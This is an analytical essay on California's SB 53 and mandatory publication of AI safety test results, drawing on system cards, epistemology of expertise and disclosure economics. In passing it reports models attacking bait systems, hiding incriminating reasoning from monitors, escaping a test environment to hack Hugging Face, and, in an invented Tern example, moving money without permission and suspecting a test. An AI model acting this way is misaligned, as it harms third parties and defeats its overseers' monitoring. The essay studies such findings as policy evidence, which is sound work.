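# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety evaluation results to users who cannot assess them

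## What developers test, what they publish and who reads it

Laws mandating disclosure of AI safety evaluation results require companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish what they found when they tested those systems for danger. California enacted such a law in September 2025. The results are technical and often very long, and most users cannot judge them or easily tell whether the testers did competent work.

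The law concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so the California legislature used the amount of computation used in training. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning (AGORA's database copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

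### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether a model can or would cause harm, or whether its safeguards hold. The field has no standard terms for these tests. Their methods and purposes also differ substantially, according to the *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, include a clear example of each main kind.

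A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one in which the company gave Astra known software security flaws and measured how well it could turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recent serious flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that set too.

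Behavioural evaluations test what a model does when it has a choice. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking exercise, some of them impossible, and added nearby security systems as bait, which the model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol attacked these systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did.

To test safeguards, evaluators send the model jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals, and count how often it still refuses. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

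Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed in its highest danger category for hacking and also, by the company's account, its best-aligned model to date. Both findings can be true, but they don't give a single answer to someone who only wants to know whether Astra is safe. The meaning of a result also depends on the test conditions. Developers run some tests without mitigations (the safeguards they add to a model or its service) to learn the worst the model could do, and others with mitigations to learn what the public will encounter. OpenAI ran its bait test without the ordinary product's cyber safeguards, and the scores for writing attacks reflect a special tier of access that ordinary users do not have.

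### The safety framework and the system card

A test score is hard to interpret unless someone has decided beforehand which scores should cause alarm. Developers do this in a safety framework, a published policy that says which risks they test for, which results count as dangerous and what they will do if they get those results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety research group METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

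Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model at the next level down, "High", needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

A developer publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. Somebody has to decide whether those results meet the threshold in the developer's framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, after more testing, it announced that Astra had reached that level. The further evidence included sessions with experts in which the model broke out of a hardened browser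 and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold, as OpenAI quotes it, refers to "many" systems but does not give a number, so the company used its own judgement in going from those two targets to "many".

The biology tests show more clearly that a score measures a threshold only indirectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, for the general public, has more blocks on risky biology and hacking than Mythos, which is for vetted users. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Nobody can test that directly, so the company uses proxy tests. It had decided that a score above 0.80 on two long tasks about acquiring a virus would be notable, and the model scored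 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, far short of even the "low concern" mark.

Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, applied the matching safeguards, and judged the remaining risk low but not negligible. Several of the scores came from an earlier version that lacked the safety training and is not available to the public. A reader who sees only that the model scored 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 could easily mistake passing that mark on a proxy test for crossing CB-1.

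### What a user faces

That chain of reasoning fills a few pages of a very long document. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) puts the card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at more than 200 pages. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model runs to page 212. The dangerous-capability evaluations start on page 167, after the ordinary benchmarks, the honesty tests and a chapter on the model's own welfare. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic put them on page 14. Anthropic also revised the Opus 4.6 card on four dates between 6 February and 6 March, so early and late readers saw slightly different texts.

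Cards vary greatly in length. In Khuu and colleagues' list of OpenAI's cards, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have one page each, GPT-4 has 60 and GPT-5 about as many, but GPT-5.1 has only five. Their study also gives some idea of how long close reading takes. Two annotators, one versed in AI safety and one in machine learning, met with a third expert to agree on which claims the GPT-5 card contained. They found 74, and the meetings took about ten hours over three weeks.

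Even regular readers of model cards skip parts of them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of these documents counts 319 pages in that model's card and admits to skipping various things. A later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, suggests that confused readers ask Fable, Opus or Sol. All three are AI models, and Fable is the one under review.

Developers do publish shorter accounts. In one sentence, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, rates the model's safety profile as good as or better than that of any other frontier model and refers readers to the "extensive system card". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is more useful. One of its seven points discloses a drawback, that Astra is less likely than Sol to leave incriminating material in its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. A patient non-specialist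 could read the overview in ten minutes, but it uses the terms "steganographic CoT reasoning", which it explains, and "Pareto improvement", which it does not. Readers also have to take each comparison on trust.

### Four duties and three readers

Arguments about "transparency" often conflate four duties that a legislature can impose separately. A duty to test requires a developer to run evaluations. A duty to report requires it to send the results to a government, perhaps in confidence, and a duty to publish requires it to make them public. A duty not to mislead requires that whatever the developer says be true, so a company that has tested nothing and said nothing can comply with it.

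California's SB 53 includes some form of all four duties, though some are weaker than others. According to the text in AGORA, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, send the state confidential summaries about the internal use of their models, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to test is the weakest. The act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, it prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks.

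Users, from a pupil with a chatbot to a small firm that runs its accounts through one, can decide whether to use a model, for what, and how far to trust it. Outside specialists, such as academics and independent evaluators, can look for errors and object in public, though they usually depend on what the developer chooses to show. A regulator can have legal power to demand more information, keep it secret where publication would be dangerous, and punish developers. It is fairly clear what a specialist or a regulator might do with a virology score, but much less clear what a user might do with it.

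Advocates of disclosure do not always distinguish between these readers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that transparency can help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. But when they draw a lesson from the tobacco industry, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they name "policymakers and external experts" as the recipients of the information and leave out consumers.

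### From model cards to SB 53

Developers began publishing test results as a professional custom. According to Khuu and colleagues, model cards appeared in 2019 to set out a model's specifications, intended use and test results. System cards, which also cover the product around the model, have gradually replaced them in industry. In July 2023 many leading companies made voluntary safety commitments, which included model evaluation, according to a UK government paper on safety policies. The first safety framework followed that September.

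The United States first made disclosure compulsory in October 2023, when an executive order from President Biden obliged developers of major AI systems to share safety test results with the Commerce Department rather than the public. Three months later, AP reported that companies did not yet have to comply with a common standard for the tests. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described the order as rescinded. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more later made the same promise. In December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework.

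Senator Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, went well beyond publication. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, retain outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach with public disclosure, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection.

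Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered disclosure and whistleblower protection. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped as the bill moved through the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature justified mandatory disclosure in the act's findings by noting that, although companies already published voluntarily, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The act came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. It requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but a developer may use its system card for this, so the act largely made an existing practice mandatory.

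SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases, and if the ban worked, it would have protected even users who never read a safety report. SB 53 instead requires disclosure, which protects those users only if somebody reads the results and acts on them, or if the prospect of publication makes developers more careful. Disclosure can also misinform users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that model cards vary so widely in depth that some models may falsely appear safer than others. The central question about such laws is therefore what publication can do for users who cannot assess the results.

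## The argument that people who cannot judge experts need compulsory disclosure

One case for compulsory publication starts from the ignorance of users. In numbered form, it runs:

1. Users depend on developers' experts to learn whether a model is safe.
2. Users cannot judge how competent those experts are.
3. Developers gain by showing good results and hiding bad ones.
4. Therefore the law must force developers to disclose their results.

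The argument needs a further premise, that disclosure would help these users, and their inability to judge experts makes that doubtful. Someone who cannot tell a competent virologist from an incompetent one will probably have as much trouble judging the virologist's results. The argument also leaves out other remedies, such as a licensing requirement for AI models or liability for developers whose models cause harm. The literature behind each premise is still useful because it helps show who might benefit from disclosure if users do not benefit directly.

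### Dependence on experts

Users depend on experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layman who believes something because an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman has not done the research, perhaps never could, and may be unable to assess or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig thinks the belief can still be rational, as long as the layman has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

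Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Similarly, probably no one employee could vouch for all of a system card that covers topics from virology to honesty tests.

Users can discover some faults through ordinary use. A firm that does its accounts with a chatbot will eventually notice bad arithmetic, but it will not learn from that work whether the chatbot would help a stranger acquire a virus. The premise that users cannot judge these systems is therefore strongest for dangerous capabilities, which are also the main concern of laws like SB 53.

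Hardwig concludes that in matters where there are experts, a rational layman should usually not make up his own mind. This is an awkward conclusion for advocates of disclosure to users. A patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little. A user who reads the biology chapter of a system card and decides that the model is harmless is doing much the same thing.

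But Hardwig accepts that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He adds that these faults matter less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will find the biased ones. A developer's testers plainly have a stake in the outcome, since they work for the company that sells the model. If the company keeps their results private, outsiders can only choose whether to trust them. Publishing the results lets other specialists test them, which is a better reason to publish than the hope that users will check the results themselves.

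### What a novice can judge

Hardwig doubts that laymen can identify competent experts. He writes that he might expose a few obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but to confirm that his doctor was incompetent he would generally need to know what doctors know. John Wentworth made a similar point about money in *What Money Cannot Buy*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could have paid almost anything for a remedy, but he could not have distinguished the one useful observation, that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not seem to get smallpox, from all the quackery. In a follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth applies this to Jeff Bezos and a cure for cancer. Even if somebody knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure, Bezos could not distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly believe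 they know. By the same reasoning, a large company that buys AI systems cannot solve the problem just by hiring experts.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He identifies five kinds of evidence that could give a novice good reason to trust one expert over a rival: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Published test results provide some of these kinds of evidence much better than others.

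The arguments in a system card consist mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can check. Some are esoteric because the novice does not know the words, such as "Pareto improvement" in OpenAI's overview of Astra. Others are easy to understand but hard to check, such as Astra's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks, because very few people can tell whether the jailbreaks were any good. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something indirectly by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a smooth debater can create the same impression. A system card presents only one side of a debate, but it can help novices in this way when critics have enough detail to object and the developer has to reply.

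Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Let H be a claim, such as "the safeguards hold", and let X be an expert who believes it. The value of X's belief as evidence depends on this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice can multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

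If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. Learning that X believes H then doubles the odds that H is true, and ten newspapers repeating X's view don't change them further. An independent tester as reliable as X who also believed H would double them again. Newspapers can repeat a published score, but an independent check requires the developer to also publish enough about its methods for others to repeat the test, or to give outsiders access to the model.

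Test results do not include the third kind of evidence, appraisals of the testers. A user could look for the testers' credentials instead. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks expertise on an eight-step scale, from laypeople through scientists in other fields and active researchers to the leaders of the field. She thinks anyone with web access can place a scientist on this scale. But to apply it to a system card, a reader needs to know who ran each test.

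The developer's interests are easy to see without any disclosure law. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The difference is large enough to make a reader wary, though it does not prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may have sponsored analyses of more promising drugs. Knowing experts' interests helps a novice choose between them only when one has a stake and the other does not. Every developer has a stake in its own results, and Goldman warns that a bias which affects a whole field is harder to spot. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy had industry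 ties that the article did not list, so a user who turns to academics for a neutral opinion may not get one.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who knows no astronomy can recognise that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Test results can contribute to such a record because they make a developer's claims about a model public, with a date, before anyone knows how the model will behave in use.

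Published results supply two of Goldman's five kinds of evidence: arguments, which users mostly cannot assess, and the beginnings of a track record. They help with two others, agreement among experts and appraisals of those experts, only if other specialists do further work.

Anderson is more confident that ordinary people can judge experts, and her tests are easier to apply. Besides expertise, she looks for signs of dishonesty, such as quoting out of context, and of irresponsibility, such as refusing to share data or repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. A novice can notice all of these without understanding the science. Compulsory disclosure gives outsiders more claims to refute, but it also makes openness weaker evidence of honesty, since a developer may be publishing only because it must.

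Anderson tries out her method on climate change. A person with a high-school education who searched for "global warming" would soon find a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. No comparable literature exists for an AI model released last week. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the field as a whole and cannot settle whether one company's virology test was sound. Where experts have not reached a consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Users can do that, but they still have to decide whether to use the model. She also concedes that many Americans rejected the consensus on climate change even though it was easy to find. The causes she lists include irresponsible media and people's readiness to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values.

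### Why a developer might keep quiet

The premise that developers have an incentive to withhold bad results is close to common sense. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, observe that firms will want to reveal good news about a product's risks but not bad news, which lowers demand and prices. Casper and colleagues give an example from AI. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one.

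Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses second-hand cars, the bad ones being "lemons", to show what can happen when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. Every car could find a buyer if buyers could see its quality. When they cannot, only owners whose cars are worth less than the price p (up to 2) will sell. The average car on offer therefore has a quality of p/2, which buyers value at 3p/4. That is less than the price, so nobody buys a car.

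The market for AI has not collapsed like this, since users can judge many of a chatbot's qualities by using it. Akerlof also makes a point that fits AI better, which is that when buyers judge products by the average quality of a group, most of the reward for making a better one goes to the whole group. A developer that pays for safety work that users cannot see improves its rivals' reputation almost as much as its own.

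Car buyers also find out before long whether they have bought a lemon, but buyers of some other products never do. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence qualities" for qualities that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the operation was necessary. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a lemons market for AI systems in an experiment, notes that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after use. Nearly everyone is in this position when it comes to catastrophic risks. A user can get excellent answers from a chatbot for a year without learning how useful it would be to a terrorist.

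Another theory suggests that the law need not require disclosure. Hotz and Xiao explain that in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers have strong incentives to disclose their quality voluntarily. If all sellers are silent, buyers assume that each is average. The best sellers then disclose to get a better price. The average quality of the remaining silent sellers falls, so the next best disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, developers would publish even their bad results, because customers would assume that undisclosed results were even worse.

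Unravelling, in which sellers disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst of silence, works only under certain conditions. Buyers must be able to rely on what sellers disclose, disclosure must cost sellers little, and buyers must know that the seller has something to reveal. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken) shows that unravelling stops working when buyers are unsure what the seller knows. People using an AI model are normally in this position. If a developer publishes nothing about virology, they cannot tell whether it found alarming results or never ran the test.

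Unravelling also requires buyers to understand what they read, and a simple example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the safety of sellers' products varies evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs a seller 10 per buyer. Buyers pay one unit of money for each point of safety. If a seller is silent, they pay according to the average safety of all silent sellers' products.

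Suppose first that every buyer can read the results. If all sellers are silent, each gets 50, so any seller above 60 earns more by disclosing. Once those sellers disclose, the rest average 30, and every seller above 40 also gains by disclosing. The average of the silent sellers falls to 20, then to 15, and keeps falling until only sellers below 20 are silent. The process stops there because silent sellers get 10 each, the same amount a seller at 20 would have left after paying to disclose.

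If a share s of buyers cannot read results and pay 50 whatever the seller does, disclosure changes only what the other buyers pay. When all sellers below some cut-off t are silent, their average is t/2, so a seller at the cut-off who discloses gains t/2 from each buyer who can read the results, or (1 − s) × t/2 averaged over all buyers. At the cut-off, this gain equals the disclosure cost of 10, so t = 20/(1 − s). When half the buyers cannot read results, only sellers above 40 disclose. When 80% cannot, the cut-off is 100, and even a perfectly safe seller only breaks even by disclosing.

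*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not disclose information voluntarily if too few customers can understand it. Fishman and Hagerty therefore expect to find mandatory disclosure where product information is relatively hard to understand, a description that fits AI safety results well. In their model, however, mandatory disclosure benefits informed customers, harms the seller and makes no difference to uninformed customers. The theory thus supports a disclosure law for a market like this one, but the law would not directly benefit the people whose ignorance was the reason for it.

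### How strongly compulsion rewards safety

In the same example, if the law forces every seller to disclose, a seller with safety q receives an average of (1 − s) × q + s × 50 from each buyer. Making its product ten points safer therefore brings in only 10 × (1 − s) more per buyer.

| Share of buyers who cannot read results | Sellers who disclose by choice | Extra income per buyer from 10 more points of safety, under compulsion |
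|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | above 40 | 5 |
| 0.8 | none | 2 |

If ten points of safety are worth 10 to each buyer and cost the seller 4 per buyer, the seller will pay for them when half its customers can read the results, because its income rises by an average of 5 per buyer. It won't when only a fifth can, because its income then rises by only 2. Compulsory disclosure still helps in that case, since the extra income would be zero without any disclosure. But 2 is a weak reward for an improvement worth 10, and publishing the results doesn't by itself increase it.

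The example also assumes that each buyer wants safety for himself, as he would want good brakes. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who had no part in choosing the model. A user who understood the system card perfectly might still prefer a more capable, more dangerous model, because he would get all the benefit and bear very little of the risk. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be even weaker for catastrophic risks than the table suggests.

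Compulsion can also discourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms choose how much to find out about their products' risks. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers. But firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavourable results, and society may be better off as a result. This is a serious problem for a law that pairs a strong duty to publish with a weak duty to test, and SB 53 tends towards that combination. Developers have other reasons to test, such as their own safety frameworks and the fear of a disaster, so the effect may be small. A legislature could also counter it by specifying which tests developers must run.

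Some theorists would compel only part of the disclosure. In Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue's *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, the efficient rule requires firms to reveal news below a certain threshold and leaves the best news voluntary, since firms will reveal it anyway. For AI, this rule would require developers to report failures and let them advertise successes. Reports would be shorter, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a failure, and Anthropic's borderline virology score shows how hard that can be. Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026) go further, describing a market in which letting sellers hide bad news about past trades can leave society better off than full disclosure, because sellers waste less effort on signalling their quality. However, the buyers in that market have private information, which users of AI models mostly lack.

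### Results that users cannot judge

The main objection is that the argument undermines itself, because users who cannot judge experts cannot judge the experts' results either, so publishing those results gives them nothing. Most users would indeed gain nothing from reading a system card, but they may still benefit from living in a society where system cards are public.

The most obvious reply is that other people can read the results for them. Goldman ends his paper by asking what kinds of intermediary could turn blind trust in experts into justified trust. For AI, auditors and raters might serve this purpose. In the pricing example, if a reliable rating helped 30 of every 80 buyers who do not read the results to understand them, s would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the reward for ten more points of safety would rise from 2 to 5. The user must then judge the intermediary, and Hardwig notes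 that checking one expert by asking another only extends a person's dependence on experts. But an intermediary need not share the developer's financial interest, and a user can compare several intermediaries, which he cannot do with a company's own unpublished tests.

Disclosures also build up a record over time. If a developer states that its safeguards are sufficient and people break them within a week, anyone can see that the developer was wrong. This only works if the original statements remain available, including the earlier versions of any card that the developer revises, as Anthropic did several times with the one for Opus 4.6.

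A clean record proves little about the risk of very rare disasters. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Suppose one developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry 0.1%. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99%. Ten clean years are therefore weak evidence that a developer is the safer of the two, because they are only about 1.1 times as likely for the safer one. Track records are much more useful for identifying developers who are wrong about frequent, visible problems, such as jailbreaks, than for identifying who is right about catastrophes.

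Another reply is that compulsory disclosure gives prosecutors something to work with, because a company that has to publish specific claims can be punished if they are false. Users can benefit from this without reading the results, since testers who fear a penalty have a reason to be careful. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) argues that the usefulness of disclosure rules depends largely on how well the authorities enforce them, and that strong enforcement makes companies keener on mandatory disclosure. Akerlof's model suggests why honest firms might want it, since dishonest sellers tend to drive out honest ones when buyers cannot detect lies. Still, the authorities need experts who can recognise a false claim about a virology test, and a claim that is true but misleading will be harder to punish.

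The last reply is that people have a right to know about risks that others impose on them, whether or not the knowledge is useful to them. On this view, a patient is entitled to see her medical file even if she cannot interpret the scans. The argument covers people who never use AI, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about markets. A democratic version draws on Anderson, who argues that policy based on complex science can be legitimate even though citizens cannot assess the science, provided they can find out whom to trust, which requires access to the relevant information. She also denies that scientists have any special expertise in value judgments. When Anthropic judged the remaining risk from its model to be low but not negligible, it needed biologists to estimate the risk, but biologists have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept it.

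A right to know only partly justifies current practice. It supports access to evaluation results, but it does not show that access makes anyone safer. It also seems to require more than developers may want to give. If people have a right to learn what risks they face, 200 technical pages satisfy that right only formally, and developers also owe them an explanation they can follow.

### O'Neill and Nguyen on transparency

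Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that transparency can do harm. She considers deception a much greater threat to trust than secrecy. Transparency removes secrets but does not necessarily reduce deception. It can even increase deception, because people tend to become evasive when they know the public will see everything they write. It can also overwhelm the public with information that nobody has sorted or checked. O'Neill argues that people need some way to test what they hear in order to place their trust well, and more documents do not automatically provide one.

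AI developers do face this danger, because staff who know that a blunt internal assessment will become public may write a vaguer one. However, O'Neill's argument applies mainly to laws that only require publication. SB 53 also imposes a duty not to mislead. The two duties work better together, because it is easier to catch a company in a lie if it has had to make detailed statements that specialists can compare with the model's behaviour. Her point about quantity is harder to answer, and a law that rewards long disclosures would make the problem worse.

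In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson doubts that transparency would lead the public to trust experts even if the public could evaluate them. That may well be true, but it is an objection only if the purpose of disclosure is to increase trust. Users ought to trust a developer less if its results are bad, and a disclosure law that lowered their trust in that case would have worked.

C. Thi Nguyen objects in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that transparency can undermine experts' honesty and their work. Experts' real reasons often depend on training and judgement that outsiders lack. When they have to justify themselves to the public, they can deceive people by inventing reasons the public will understand. Or they can limit themselves to actions they are able to explain, and the public then loses some of the benefit of their expertise. Nguyen accepts that transparency is still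 a valuable defence against corruption and bias, but he claims that it also does harm, and that the harm is greatest where expertise matters most.

This could happen in safety testing. After working with a model for a week, an experienced tester may feel that it is dangerous but have no score to support that judgment. A simple test with a clear pass mark is much easier to defend in public. If publishing results pushes developers towards such tests, the reports users get will be tidier but will address less important questions.

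The conflict Nguyen describes arises when experts must justify themselves to people who cannot follow their reasons, and it is much milder when the readers are other experts. The best answer to him is therefore for a developer to publish its full reasoning for specialists, including judgements it cannot reduce to a number, and a short account for everyone else. OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the Critical level was such a judgement, and specialists can argue about it because the company described the evidence. The short account will still simplify, and although users will not be able to tell whether it does so fairly, specialists who have read both versions can.

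## What current laws oblige developers to publish

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish only "summaries" of their safety evaluation results. It does not require a full account for specialists or a plain one for everyone else, so developers can write the summaries for virologists, customers or their own lawyers. What the law requires depends largely on its definitions.

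### Who must report, and when

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and publish no test results.

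A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Providing it to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count. The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report, so the company has some say in how often it reports.

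Companies do not have to publish reports on models they use only internally. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments for such models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish any test results for models it had not yet deployed.

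### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must state its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Users can understand all seven items without help, but none is a test result.

Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. These assessments are the ones the developer carried out under that framework, so it chooses its tests and thresholds when it writes the framework and must then summarise what those choices produced. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois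 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, treats the passage on third parties as a policy commitment that the developer describes for itself, not as a duty to have an audit.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

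Most harms that an individual user might worry about fall outside this definition. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager, though a parent would probably rather know that than how it scores in virology, and would find it easier to understand.

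The legislature found that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does not standardise it. It does not specify which tests to run, how many to run, how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full ability, what format to use or how much detail to give. It also does not define "summary". One clause encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but explicitly does not require it.

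The developer must publish the report clearly and conspicuously on its website, and may include it in a system card. No rule governs where in the card the dangerous-capability results appear, so the developer can lawfully put them deep in a long document, such as on page 167. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

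### Two summaries of the same model

An invented example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose that a large developer is about to release a model called Tern. Its report could contain the following passage:

> Under our framework, we assessed Tern for catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime and loss of control. We found these risks acceptably low with our safeguards in place. One outside organisation helped with the cyber assessment. Our safety committee reviewed the findings before release.

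Or it could contain this one:

> Our framework sets a mark of 0.80 on 40 long tasks about obtaining and growing a virus. Tern scored 0.78 without safeguards; its predecessor scored 0.61. We tried three ways of prompting Tern and gave it no extra training, so its full ability may be above the mark. Because the score was so close to the mark, we applied the safeguards that we require above it. With them, Tern refused 96% of 500 dangerous biology requests. In our own cyberattack tests, Tern took control of 9 out of 30 simulated company networks without human help. An outside evaluator had the unrestricted model for eight working days and, with different prompts, got it to take control of 13. The evaluator told us it needed more time. In 2,000 simulated office jobs, Tern moved money without permission three times. It never tried to disable monitoring, but in about a tenth of the jobs its output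 included a remark that it might be in a test. Our safety committee voted four to one for release.

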